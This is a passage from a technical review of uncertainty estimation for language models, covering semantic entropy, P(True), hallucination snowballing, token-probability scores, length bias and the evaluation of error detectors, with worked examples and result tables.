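Semantic entropy works best for an answer that makes a single claim. If a model rewrites a sentence of a biography several times, one version may describe the person's family and another their profession. These versions have different meanings but don't contradict each other, so high entropy would reflect uncertainty about what to mention next.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a language model to split the biography into claims and write, for each claim, six questions that it might answer. The original model then answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. They compute the discrete semantic entropy of those three answers together with the original claim, and average the result over the six questions. A short biography with seven claims needs about 130 extra answers.

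On the 150 claims, this procedure had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true, with or without first showing it the regenerated answers. Errors came most often from questions that missed the point of a claim. The test used few biographies, all from one model, so it shows that the approach can work but not how well it would work on other kinds of text.

Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, report a larger comparison on biographies. One method they tested generates several complete biographies and counts how many support a given claim. For the five models with available token probabilities, its AUROC averaged 0.85. The AUROC of perplexity, a score based on the average log probability of the tokens that state the claim, averaged 0.62. This is strong evidence that agreement among the biographies provides information that is hard to get from the tokens' own probabilities.

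They also tried token entropy on short answers to questions about each claim. This averaged 0.72 on the same five models, compared with 0.64 for the highest token entropy within the claim in the biography. So the text around the claim is part of the problem with token scores, although the short answers scored lower for one of the five models.

Fan and colleagues give an example where comparing whole biographies fails. A model gets a historical figure's profession wrong and invents a life story to match. A second biography is much the same, so the false claims support each other. When asked about the profession alone, the model gives inconsistent answers. Fan and colleagues' method asks such questions in a separate session without the biography. Farquhar and colleagues include the text generated so far in the prompt, which may let an early mistake influence later answers.

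### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues restored a fixed set of labels more directly. After the model answered a question, they prompted it again with the question and the proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. The score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". The softmax still covers the whole vocabulary, but with a suitable prompt nearly all the probability falls on the two labels.

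Asking the model to judge its own answer restores the conditions that made classifiers easy to monitor. Paraphrases no longer split the probability, because the answer's wording is now part of the prompt. But the same model writes and judges the answer, so if it learned something false in training, it is likely to rely on that again when judging.

P(True) also needs careful setup. Without worked examples in the prompt, Kadavath and colleagues' models gave poorly calibrated scores, usually close to 0.5. Adding up to 20 examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped considerably on short answers, but less on code and mathematical solutions. Models were also worse at judging their own answers than answers written by people. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own mistakes tend to lie close to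 the boundary between what it would accept and reject.

Limiting the softmax to two options, as P(True) does, doesn't improve the model's underlying judgement. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.70, almost the same as entropy over strings, even though it used ten sampled answers and up to 20 worked examples. It improved with model size, so it may do better on current models than on those from 2023.

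Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, combine P(True) with the grouping step of semantic entropy. They sample eight extra answers, group them by meaning, and present one answer from each group as an option in a multiple-choice question, along with "None of the above". The score is the probability that the model gives to the letter of the answer under test. They tried this on seven open models from 2024 and 2025, with trivia questions and with real search queries from a dataset called Natural Questions. The averages over the seven models were as follows:

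| Method | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Options grouped by meaning | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Every sampled answer as its own option | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| No extra samples (equivalent to P(True)) | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Comparing the first two rows directly tests the problem in the Paris example. Both use the same model and sampled answers, but only the first method merges answers with the same meaning. When "Paris" and "It's Paris" are separate options, they split the probability, and the score gets worse at finding errors. Softmax probabilities carry useful information about correctness, provided that each label stands for a different meaning.

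The method was competitive with only two extra samples, while some alternatives needed up to sixteen, so it also takes fairly little compute. It does require the option probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. The "none of the above" option may also be a weak point. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models chose it too rarely, and if the same is true of Cao and colleagues' models, a wrong answer could score well simply because the other options are worse.

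### Consistency and truth

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that these methods measure whether a model's answers agree with each other. Semantic entropy sorts answers into clusters and measures how concentrated they are, without checking any answer against the world. If the model in the Paris example had given "Lyon" a probability of 0.95 and "Paris" 0.05, its semantic entropy would still be 0.20, and a monitor would treat the wrong answer as equally safe.

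Chen and colleagues extend the argument to P(True), which they see as a test of whether an answer falls into a region of the model's hidden states that it associates with confidence. They support this with a plot in which the hidden states for high and low P(True) form separate clusters. The plot is less convincing, because the model computes P(True) from its hidden states, so we should expect some separation. But the underlying worry doesn't depend on the plot, since P(True) has no outside source of truth either.

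They also found that different methods flag different questions. They ran a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on a set of science questions and compared the 10% that each method rated most uncertain. They report the overlap as the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. The table converts this to the number of questions two methods would share if each flagged 100 out of 1,000. The "similarity score" method uses the similarities between sampled answers without sorting the answers into groups.

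| Methods | Reported overlap | Shared questions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.080 | 15 |
| Semantic entropy and similarity score | 0.134 | 24 |
| Similarity score and P(True) | 0.224 | 37 |
| Two random lists | 0.053 | 10 |

Semantic entropy and P(True) agree only slightly more often than chance, which casts doubt on the idea that these scores are different estimates of one quantity, the model's uncertainty. The small overlap between semantic entropy and the similarity score is especially surprising, since both measure variation between sampled answers. One possible cause is that semantic entropy takes only a few distinct values when the sample is small, so many questions tie and the choice of the top 10% is partly arbitrary.

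Methods with low overlap can still be useful together. If semantic entropy and P(True) each catch real errors that the other misses, a monitor that combines them could catch more than either does alone. The overlap figures alone can't confirm this, because they don't show how many of the flagged answers were wrong.

Consistency still predicts correctness when errors vary from sample to sample. A question often has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model that guesses because it lacks the relevant knowledge will tend to give different answers each time. Farquhar and colleagues use the word "confabulations" for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy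 to detect such errors and explicitly exclude those that a model repeats consistently.

How far this reply goes depends on how many errors are inconsistent, and the AUROC limits how many can be consistent. Suppose that a share $s$ of wrong answers is so consistent that their scores look just like those of correct answers. Each would then rank as more suspicious than a random correct answer half the time. Even if all the other wrong answers ranked above every correct one, the AUROC would be only $1 - s/2$. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average of 0.79, so $s$ was at most 0.42, and at least 58% of the wrong answers in their tests must have left some trace in the variation between samples. Those models date from 2023, and the share may be different for current ones.

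Chen and colleagues reply that such averages hide the most dangerous cases. A high AUROC can come largely from easy questions, while users are most likely to trust the errors that a model repeats with confidence. They would rather measure how many errors a monitor catches when it is allowed false alarms on fewer than one in 1,000 correct answers. They also want outside checks, such as running generated code or comparing individual claims with search results. Farquhar accepts the limitation, if not the conclusion. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," he said in a University of Oxford (2024) news release.

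## Each probability depends on the text already written

A softmax probability is the chance that the model would write a particular token next, given the prefix, not the chance that the resulting statement is true. A classifier's input comes from outside the model, but much of a language model's prefix may be its own earlier output, including any mistakes. *Unconditional Truthfulness* (Vazhentsev, Fadeeva et al., 2025) points out that the model in effect treats everything it has generated so far as correct.

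### One doubtful token and fifty confident ones

Suppose a user asks whether 9,677 is a prime number, which it is. The model gives the opening "No" a probability of 0.48, "Yes" 0.42, and ten other openings 0.01 each. It writes "No", then supports this answer with a made-up factorisation of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98. The geometric mean of the 51 probabilities, a common way to combine them, is 0.966.

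If the model had written "Yes" and supported it just as fluently, the mean would have been 0.964. One of the two answers must be wrong, yet their scores are almost the same. The model's uncertainty shows at only one token, and a longer explanation reduces that token's effect on the mean. With 5 supporting tokens the mean is 0.87, and with 500 it is 0.98. A monitor that scores each sentence separately would not flag the sentence with the false factorisation, because the model had already written "No" when it computed that sentence's probabilities.

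The high probabilities may be reasonable as predictions of text, since a factorisation usually follows a statement like "No, 9,677 is not prime".

Vazhentsev and colleagues show the same pattern in a real output. They asked the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 which language has the most speakers in the world without being an official language of the United States. The model began its answer with "Spanish", which is wrong, and then repeated the wording of the question. Only the first token had a low probability. An uncertainty score based on the token probabilities was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer's measured quality was close to zero.

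A model may be uncertain at tokens after the first. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) describes an answer in which entropy jumps twice, first when the model selects Britain and again when it selects the name Nicola. The text already written almost determines the words in between.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A model can also support an early mistake with false statements that it would reject if asked about them separately. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of twelve flights connected two cities. All the numbers were prime, and the right answer to every other question was no.

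GPT-4 began its answers with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time, and ChatGPT 98%. ChatGPT was right on 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on only 17%. Whenever they were wrong, they went on to justify the answer. GPT-4 claimed that 9,677 was 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9,685. When asked in a new session about the false claim alone, such as whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 87%.

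Because the claims in the second session were false, a model that tends to answer "no" would do well, so the 87% may overstate GPT-4's knowledge. But some of its replies clearly drew on knowledge. After naming John P. Hale as a senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, it gave his college as Bowdoin in the second session.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the first mistake to how little computation the model can do before it writes a word. Testing whether a large number is prime takes many steps, and the model has only one pass through its layers before it writes "Yes" or "No". When they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the error rate fell to zero on the senator questions, and to at most 10% on the prime numbers and 30% on the flights. However, about 95% of the remaining wrong answers from GPT-4 contained a false claim that GPT-4 could recognise as false.

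Current models usually reason before they answer, so they probably commit to an answer in the first word less often. But they can also commit to a mistake in the middle of the reasoning. In one flight puzzle, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights from city E when there were two, and based its next step on the flight that didn't exist. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to learned associations between words. In its account, a false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the prefix strengthens the association with a wrong continuation.

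Zhang and colleagues showed that a model can write a false claim because of the text before it, even when the model has the knowledge to reject the claim. They compared texts rather than token probabilities, so we can't tell from their results how much confidence a monitor would have measured in the false claims.

### High entropy often marks a choice, not a mistake

Most high-entropy tokens are not mistakes, so a monitor that flagged them would raise mostly false alarms, even if the model's doubt is concentrated in a few tokens.

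*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. Just over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% were above 0.672. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which connect one part of an argument to the next. Word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas had the lowest. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forks" because several lines of reasoning can continue from them.

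They tested this idea by using one temperature for the forks, the tokens with entropy above 0.672, and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature at the forks reduced the model's scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forks gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, which could turn the output into nonsense. If high entropy were mainly a sign of error, lowering the temperature at the forks should have raised the scores.

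A monitor with an entropy threshold of 0.672 would flag about 2,000 tokens in a 10,000-token solution. These would include the doubtful "No" in the example above, which has an entropy of 1.18, but also many instances of "however" and "thus".

Most of these high-entropy tokens may not be real forks. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that under 10% of them help to plan the solution, and that most reflect variation in phrasing. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) explains how a single entropy value can combine uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about content. In a constructed example, the choice of connecting word is open at the start of a new thought, but the entropy of the content that follows is only 0.08 nats. In the middle of a calculation, the wording is settled and the entropy of the content is 1.34 nats. Content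 entropy would be more useful for detecting errors, but the softmax output mixes it with entropy from wording. Researchers also disagree about what remains after the two are separated. According to *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), it is unclear whether high-entropy tokens mark real forks or low model confidence.

Averaging the entropy over the whole text doesn't solve the problem. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy add almost nothing to the total, so the average roughly reflects how many transition words the text contains. A careful solution with frequent checks could therefore have a higher average entropy than a careless one.

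This is consistent with the earlier finding that entropy tends to rise at the first mistake in a chain of reasoning. Mistakes may well be more common at forks than elsewhere, while most forks lead to no mistake. Low entropy doesn't guarantee that a token is correct either. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) reports that low-entropy tokens mostly carry out a path the model has already chosen, but that some are overconfident hallucinations, as we should expect when the chosen path is wrong.

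### How decoding settings change the text and the scores

Decoding settings change which text the model writes, and they can also change the probabilities that a monitor receives. Besides setting a temperature, many systems truncate the distribution before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps tokens in descending order of probability until their total probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

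The table shows the effect on the prime number example, assuming that each supporting token has a single rival with a probability of 0.02.

| Distribution the monitor reads | "No" | Each supporting token | Geometric mean | Entropy at first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.966 | 1.18 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.9996 | 0.988 | 0.71 |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.9 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.988 | 0.69 |
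| Greedy, as top-k with k = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The settings alone cause these differences. A monitor should therefore use the unadjusted probabilities if they are available, and it should use the same temperature for every output it compares.

Monitors that compare repeated answers also fail under greedy decoding. The model would open with "No" every time, so ten answers would all agree and their semantic entropy would be zero. With ordinary sampling at temperature 1, the chance that all ten open with "No" is under 0.1%.

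Sampling reveals the model's uncertainty, but it doesn't stop an early error from leading to more errors. Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding in their main experiments. When they repeated the experiments at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9, the rates of errors and snowballed claims stayed about as high. This makes sense because sampling changes which answer the model starts with but not how it continues. They argue that top-k and nucleus sampling can only make the model more likely to commit to an answer early. In the example, nucleus sampling removes the ten rarer openings, some of which might have started with a calculation. Beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and compares their total probabilities, might select a better opening. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test it because OpenAI's interface didn't support it.

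Very low entropy can be a warning sign in long outputs. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, studied nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and describe how long outputs can collapse into confident repetition. Once a sentence has appeared several times, the next copy is easy to predict. They list greedy and low-temperature decoding as factors that make this worse, and found that entropy dropped further when they stored a model's weights with 4 bits each. Their monitor counts entropy as a warning sign if it is too low or too high, and combines it with two signals from inside the model.

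### Long answers with exact solutions

None of these experiments measured how well token probabilities pick out the wrong parts of a long answer. That is hard to measure in ordinary prose, where people can disagree about which parts are wrong. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids this problem by using the SALT benchmark, in which every question has one exact long answer. Its main analysis uses six tasks.

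| Task | What the model has to write | Questions | Atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The output of a Python function | 148 | 1,934 |
| Logic | The truth values that follow from some formulas | 400 | 8,410 |
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 300 | 863 |
| Kronecker product | Each entry of one matrix times each entry of another | 300 | 8,618 |
| DNA | The partner of each letter in a sequence (A with T, C with G) | 300 | 28,972 |
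| Word collection | All words of one kind in a passage, in order | 300 | 6,000 |

An atom is the smallest piece of an answer that has meaning on its own, such as one entry of a matrix. A line is a larger group, such as a row. A program marks each piece by comparing it with the piece at the same position in the solution. If the correct entry is 135, the program marks both "13" and "−135" wrong.

Exact marking matters because wrong labels hide differences between monitors. Amit and colleagues calculated that if 10% of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect monitor would appear to have an AUROC of only 0.90.

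If a model leaves out one item, every later item is in the wrong place, and the marking program may mark those items wrong even though the model copied or calculated them correctly. Amit and colleagues also tried aligning the two sequences before marking, which raised the measured accuracy, especially in logic. They kept the strict rule for the main results because a value in the wrong row of a matrix is still a mistake. This rule seems fair for judging models but slightly harsh for judging monitors, because a misplaced item may have little effect on the probabilities.

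The evaluation covered 55 models, including 46 open models with 0.5 billion to 358 billion parameters and nine closed commercial models of unknown size, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models got 68% of the atoms right in code but only 38% in DNA, where the rule is trivial but the sequence is long.

### Editing the prefix

The models were more accurate near the start of an answer than near the end. When 15% of the earlier atoms were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. This alone doesn't prove that early errors cause later ones, because a model may make mistakes throughout its answer to a hard question.

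Amit and colleagues therefore edited a model's own partial answers, replacing some correct atoms with wrong ones or some wrong atoms with correct ones, and had the model write the next atom again. They compared the result with what the same model had written at that position after the unedited text. They used the DNA task because each letter's partner depends only on the input, so changing an earlier letter in the answer doesn't change the correct continuation.

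Corrupting the prefix lowered the chance of a correct next atom by 23 percentage points on average, while correcting it raised the chance by 12. In an analysis that included the correctness of both the whole prefix and the last ten atoms, the whole prefix had about twice the effect.

This is good evidence that errors cause further errors, even in a task where the model could safely ignore what it has written. The reason is less clear. The model may use the letters it has already written to track its position in the input, in which case a corrupted prefix would make it lose track. That mechanism would differ from inventing a factorisation to support a wrong "No".

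Accuracy also fell with length. Amit and colleagues call this effect bounded because 95% of the drop came within the first 67 atoms, but the drop was large. Even with a completely correct prefix, the chance of a correct next atom fell from 0.92 at the start to 0.23 at the longest lengths tested, according to their statistical model. They didn't vary length experimentally, so some of the drop may have other causes.

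### Finding the wrong part of a long answer

The token probabilities did not fall in step with this drop in accuracy. Amit and colleagues took the average probability of each atom's tokens as its confidence and measured the calibration error at different positions. The error rose from about 0.2 near the start to above 0.5 near the end. Since accuracy fell over the same span, the models were almost certainly becoming overconfident, much as in the lock-in example.

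Poor calibration is harder to fix when the scores also rank atoms poorly. For many models, the AUROC for atoms within a single response was between 0.45 and 0.7. At the lower end, a wrong atom gets a higher confidence score than a correct one slightly more than half the time.

The ranking can look much better when researchers pool atoms from many responses. Suppose the response to an easy question contains nine right atoms and one wrong one, all with a confidence of 0.9, and the response to a hard question contains one right atom and nine wrong ones, all with a confidence of 0.5. Within either response the AUROC is 0.5, because every atom has the same score. When the twenty atoms are pooled, the AUROC is 0.90, because the scores separate the easy question from the hard one, even though they don't help identify the wrong atoms within either response.

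Ranking was better for lines than for atoms, by a statistically clear margin. The gap was small for DNA and large for word collection, and Amit and colleagues don't claim to explain it fully. One possible reason is that a line is likely to include the doubtful token even if the wrong atom comes a little later. Because the comparison used pooled scores, it doesn't establish that a monitor can find the wrong line within a single answer.

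For ranking, the best score was the sum of the log probabilities of a piece's tokens. This score is lower for longer pieces, which may help here if longer numbers are harder to calculate. For calibration, several scores did about equally well, with the highest token probability in the piece narrowly ahead. Asking the model to judge its answer, either by stating a confidence or with P(True), did worse than the best token-probability scores at both ranking and calibration. But the model had to judge all the pieces of a long answer in one prompt, which is harder than judging a single short answer.

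Amit and colleagues also tried to recalibrate the scores by sorting them into bins and replacing each one with its bin's accuracy. This gave the lowest calibration error but made the ranking worse. Binning gives many different scores the same value and can change their order.

### Reasoning raises accuracy but worsens the ranking

Amit and colleagues compared pairs of models of the same size and design, with one model in each pair trained to reason before answering. They also tested the ordinary models when prompted to reason step by step. Reasoning made the answers more accurate and the scores better calibrated, but made it harder to tell right pieces from wrong ones.

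The size of the effect is uncertain. The main text reports a 78% gain in accuracy and a 23% fall in AUROC, both relative to the model without reasoning. The appendix gives median falls in AUROC of only about 2% for prompting, 5% for reasoning models, and 12% for reasoning models that also got the prompt. Starting from an AUROC of 0.70, a 5% fall gives 0.67 and a 23% fall gives 0.54, so which figure is typical matters in practice. The better calibration seems to come entirely from the higher accuracy, since reasoning had no significant effect on calibration once the analysis accounted for accuracy.

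Conditional probabilities probably explain the worse ranking. Amit and colleagues scored only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Once the model has worked out a matrix entry in its reasoning, it only has to copy that entry into the answer, and it can copy a wrong number as confidently as a right one. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *U-Space* that uncertainty may arise midway through a derivation and be hidden by an authoritative final answer. A monitor for a reasoning model would therefore also need the probabilities from the reasoning, where harmless forks would again be a problem.

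SALT's tasks are quite unlike open prose. Each has only one acceptable wording, so paraphrases can't explain the weak ranking. The tasks also severely test a model's ability to keep its place in a long string of letters or numbers, which matters much less in an essay. Amit and colleagues checked whether the scores that did best on SALT also did best elsewhere. For ranking lines, agreement was fairly good with a set of competition mathematics problems (a correlation of 0.68) but weak with a broad multiple-choice test. The exact AUROCs probably don't carry over to biographies or summaries, but the warning about pooled scores does.

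### Correcting for dependence between tokens

Some methods try to carry the doubt about early tokens forward to the later ones. Vazhentsev and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified model in which each token is either true or false and depends only on the one before it:

$$p(T_i) = p(T_i \mid T_{i-1})\,p(T_{i-1}) + p(T_i \mid F_{i-1})\,\bigl(1 - p(T_{i-1})\bigr)$$

Here $T_i$ means that token $i$ is true and $F_{i-1}$ that the previous token is false. In this simplified model, softmax provides only $p(T_i \mid T_{i-1})$, the probability that a token is true if the previous one was. Suppose this is 0.98, the previous token has a 0.48 chance of being true, and $p(T_i \mid F_{i-1})$, the probability that a token is true if the previous one was false, is 0.05. The chance that the current token is true is then 0.98 × 0.48 + 0.05 × 0.52, or about 0.50, but a monitor that relied on the softmax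 value alone would use 0.98.

The 5% is the missing piece, since the model never reports it. The method's first version, which Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) published under the same title, trained a small regression model to estimate this term. It used only the previous token, on the grounds that Gemma 7B paid the most attention to that token in 76% of cases. (Attention weights are the numbers that determine how much a layer takes from each earlier position.)

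The 2025 version, TAD (trainable attention-based dependency), drops the formula and learns the corrected confidence directly. For each token, Vazhentsev and colleagues train a linear regression to predict how closely the whole answer matches a reference answer. Its inputs are the token probabilities, the attention weights to up to ten preceding tokens, and the corrected confidence of those tokens. Because the regression needs its own earlier outputs, they train it twice, using the first model's predictions to train the second. In most tasks, the answer's final score is the average of its tokens' scores.

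The evaluation of TAD discarded up to half of the answers, starting with the most suspicious, and scored how much this improved the average quality of the rest. Discarding at random scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1. On eleven datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, TAD averaged 0.55 and the next-best trained detector 0.51. The probability of the whole answer averaged 0.34, and semantic entropy, estimated from five samples, averaged 0.21. An earlier method called Focus, which carries uncertainty forward with a fixed rule based on attention, averaged 0.31. TAD added 5% to the running time, compared with 430% for semantic entropy.

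It isn't clear that TAD's impressive results come from carrying uncertainty forward from earlier tokens. A version using only the attention weights did much better than one using only the probabilities and earlier scores, and combining them improved the results only slightly more. The attention weights may be informative on their own. When Llama wrongly wrote that the Sahara was the largest desert in the world, one part of the network that usually attended strongly to the previous token did so much less at "The Sahara". TAD also isn't designed to locate an error within an answer, because every token in the answer gets the same target during training.

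TAD also depends on suitable training data. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on other question-answering datasets and tested it on a new one, it averaged 0.43, just above the 0.42 for the probability of the whole answer. TAD did significantly worse than that probability when moved from question answering to summarisation or translation. It also needs access to the model itself because it uses attention weights.

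Removing the prefix is a simpler way to deal with the dependence. Zhang and colleagues did this when they asked about 13 and 9,677 in a new session, and Fan and colleagues' method does it for the claims in a biography. This requires extra generation but no training data, and it works through an ordinary commercial interface. It can catch a false claim that the model wrote only because of its earlier text, but not one that the model would repeat in a new session.

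## Turning token probabilities into a score for an answer or a claim

An answer of thirteen tokens has thirteen probabilities, and a monitor must combine them into one number to compare that answer with another. The choice of formula made little difference in a classifier, but in text, different formulas can rank the same two sentences differently by how likely they are to be wrong.

### Five formulas and two sentences

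Suppose a model writes a false sentence in which twelve tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the thirteenth, a wrong year, has 0.35. It also writes a true sentence in which eight tokens have 0.95 and five have 0.6, because another word would have fit equally well at those five points (such as "began" instead of "started"). The table gives five common scores for each sentence, where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, $H_t$ is the entropy at that step, and $L$ is the number of tokens.

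| Score | Formula | False sentence | True sentence | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | $\sum_t \ln p_t$ | −1.67 | −2.96 | False |
| Length-normalised log-probability | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_t \ln p_t$ | −0.13 | −0.23 | False |
| Perplexity | $\exp(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_t \ln p_t)$ | 1.14 | 1.26 | False |
| Lowest token probability | $\min_t p_t$ | 0.35 | 0.60 | True |
| Mean entropy | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_t H_t$ | 0.36 | 0.38 | False |

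Perplexity and the geometric mean of the token probabilities are both monotonic functions of the length-normalised log-probability, so all three always rank texts in the same order. The geometric mean is 0.88 for the false sentence and 0.80 for the true one. The plain sum of log-probabilities gives the same ranking here because both sentences have thirteen tokens. All of these scores combine uncertainty regardless of its cause. The five harmless choices of wording contribute 2.55 to the total, while the wrong year contributes only 1.05.

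Mean entropy depends on the probabilities of the tokens the model didn't choose, so that row requires assumptions about them. Each token at 0.95 has one alternative at 0.05, each choice of wording has one alternative at 0.4, and thirteen other years share the remaining 0.65 equally. If twenty-six other years share the 0.65 instead, the false sentence's mean entropy rises to 0.40 and the order reverses.

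The lowest token probability identifies the wrong year, but it would fail if the true sentence contained a word with a probability of 0.3 because several synonyms would also fit. It also becomes less reliable as the text gets longer. If 5% of harmless tokens have a probability below 0.35, a correct sentence of 13 tokens has a 49% chance of containing at least one, and a correct paragraph of 100 tokens has a 99% chance.

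Most of this arithmetic goes back to *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020), which studied translation and speech recognition. Malinin and Gales treat a whole text as one outcome, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and measure uncertainty by the entropy over all possible texts. Computing that entropy exactly is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ texts of ten tokens. They instead estimate it from sampled texts, by averaging either the texts' log-probabilities or the entropies at each step along them. Averaging entropies may give steadier estimates when there are few samples, while averaging log-probabilities is more sensitive to which texts are sampled. They divide by length because distributions over longer texts can have more entropy.

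Malinin and Gales also had a way to separate the two kinds of doubt in the example, by measuring how much the probabilities differ between several models trained on the same task. If every model splits its probability between "began" and "started", the difference is small because both words are acceptable. If each model gives the highest probability to a different year, the difference is large, which suggests that the models have not learned the right one. Later work on large models mostly leaves this comparison out. Training and running several copies of a large language model is expensive, so most monitors have to use the probabilities from a single model.

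### Length bias

The sequence log-probability falls with every token, even correct ones. A correct answer of 33 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a total probability of 0.18, slightly below the 0.19 of the false sentence. A monitor using this score would therefore rank the correct answer as more suspicious.

Dividing by length creates the opposite problem, because confident tokens dilute a doubtful one, as they did in the prime number example.

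*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects on question answering with four models and four datasets. The rank correlation between sequence probability and the number of tokens had a magnitude of about 0.9, so this score is close to a measure of length. The correlation for perplexity had a magnitude of 0.3 and the opposite sign.

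A score that depends on length can look like a good error detector if the marking also depends on length. Many studies mark answers with ROUGE-L, which is based on the length of the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference. Its usual form, the F1 score, penalises extra words. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29, because five of its six words are not in the reference. At the common threshold of 0.5, the full sentence is marked wrong. It also tends to have a lower sequence probability, so a monitor that flags low-probability answers appears to have detected an error, even though the answer is correct.

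Santilli and colleagues compared several methods of marking answers with human judgement on 450 answers. They measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5 scored about 0, while a language model prompted to act as a judge scored about 0.85, as high as the agreement between the human annotators. The ROUGE-L score depends heavily on the threshold, and was about 0.46 when the threshold was 0.1.

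The choice of marking method also changed which detectors ranked highest. Simply counting an answer's tokens was competitive with real detectors when the marking used word overlap, but came last when a language model did the marking. Santilli and colleagues also prove that this kind of distortion is general: marking mistakes only add noise if they are unrelated to a detector's scores, but if both depend on the same third factor, the mistakes bias the comparison towards some detectors.

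In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) give a formula for the harmless case, in which labels are wrong at random. If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, an AUROC of $A$ becomes $A(1-2p)+p$. With 10% wrong labels, 0.80 becomes 0.74 and 0.70 becomes 0.66, so the better detector still scores higher.

They then asked how much a researcher could raise a method's ranking by choosing the most favourable way to mark the answers. The table shows how often a method ranked in the top three. The middle column averages over several language-model judges.

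| Method | Several judges | Most favourable marking |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Log-probability of the greedy answer | 38% | 69% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 31% | 56% |

The same method can go from rarely among the best to often among the best. The last row complicates Santilli and colleagues' account, since counting tokens made the top three in almost a third of cases even with several judges. Length may sometimes carry real information, for instance if a model writes more when it doesn't know the answer.

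Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging over several judges that differ in model and prompt. Using four judges roughly halved the random variation in a method's measured performance. They also suggest using tasks whose answers can be checked exactly, such as code or mathematics, and combining many tests into an Elo rating, which is used to rank chess players by their game results.

### Weighting tokens by relevance

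The false sentence looks safe because the average gives its year the same weight as every other token. Duan, Cheng and colleagues try to give more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning in *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023). In their example, a user asks what to call an object's mass divided by its volume, and the model answers "density of an object". Only "density" matters much, but the model is very uncertain about "of".

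Their token-level method, TokenSAR, has three steps.

1. A program deletes one token from the answer, and a small model rates how similar the question and answer are in meaning before and after. The token's relevance is one minus this similarity.
2. After doing this for every token, the program divides each relevance by the total, so that the weights add up to one.
3. It multiplies each token's negative log-probability by its weight and adds up the results.

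Suppose that deleting the year from either sentence gives a relevance of 0.6 and deleting any other token gives 0.05. The year then has half of the total weight. If the year is one of the tokens with probability 0.95 in the true sentence, the false sentence scores 0.55 and the true one 0.15, so the false sentence correctly gets the higher score.

The gains in practice were much smaller. Duan and colleagues tested four models with 13 or 33 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. TokenSAR had an average AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.675 for the plain sum and 0.644 for the length-normalised version. TokenSAR is a weighted average, so the length-normalised score is the closer comparison, and the gain over it looks useful. But they marked answers using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5, which tends to inflate the plain sum's AUROC and makes all three figures hard to interpret.

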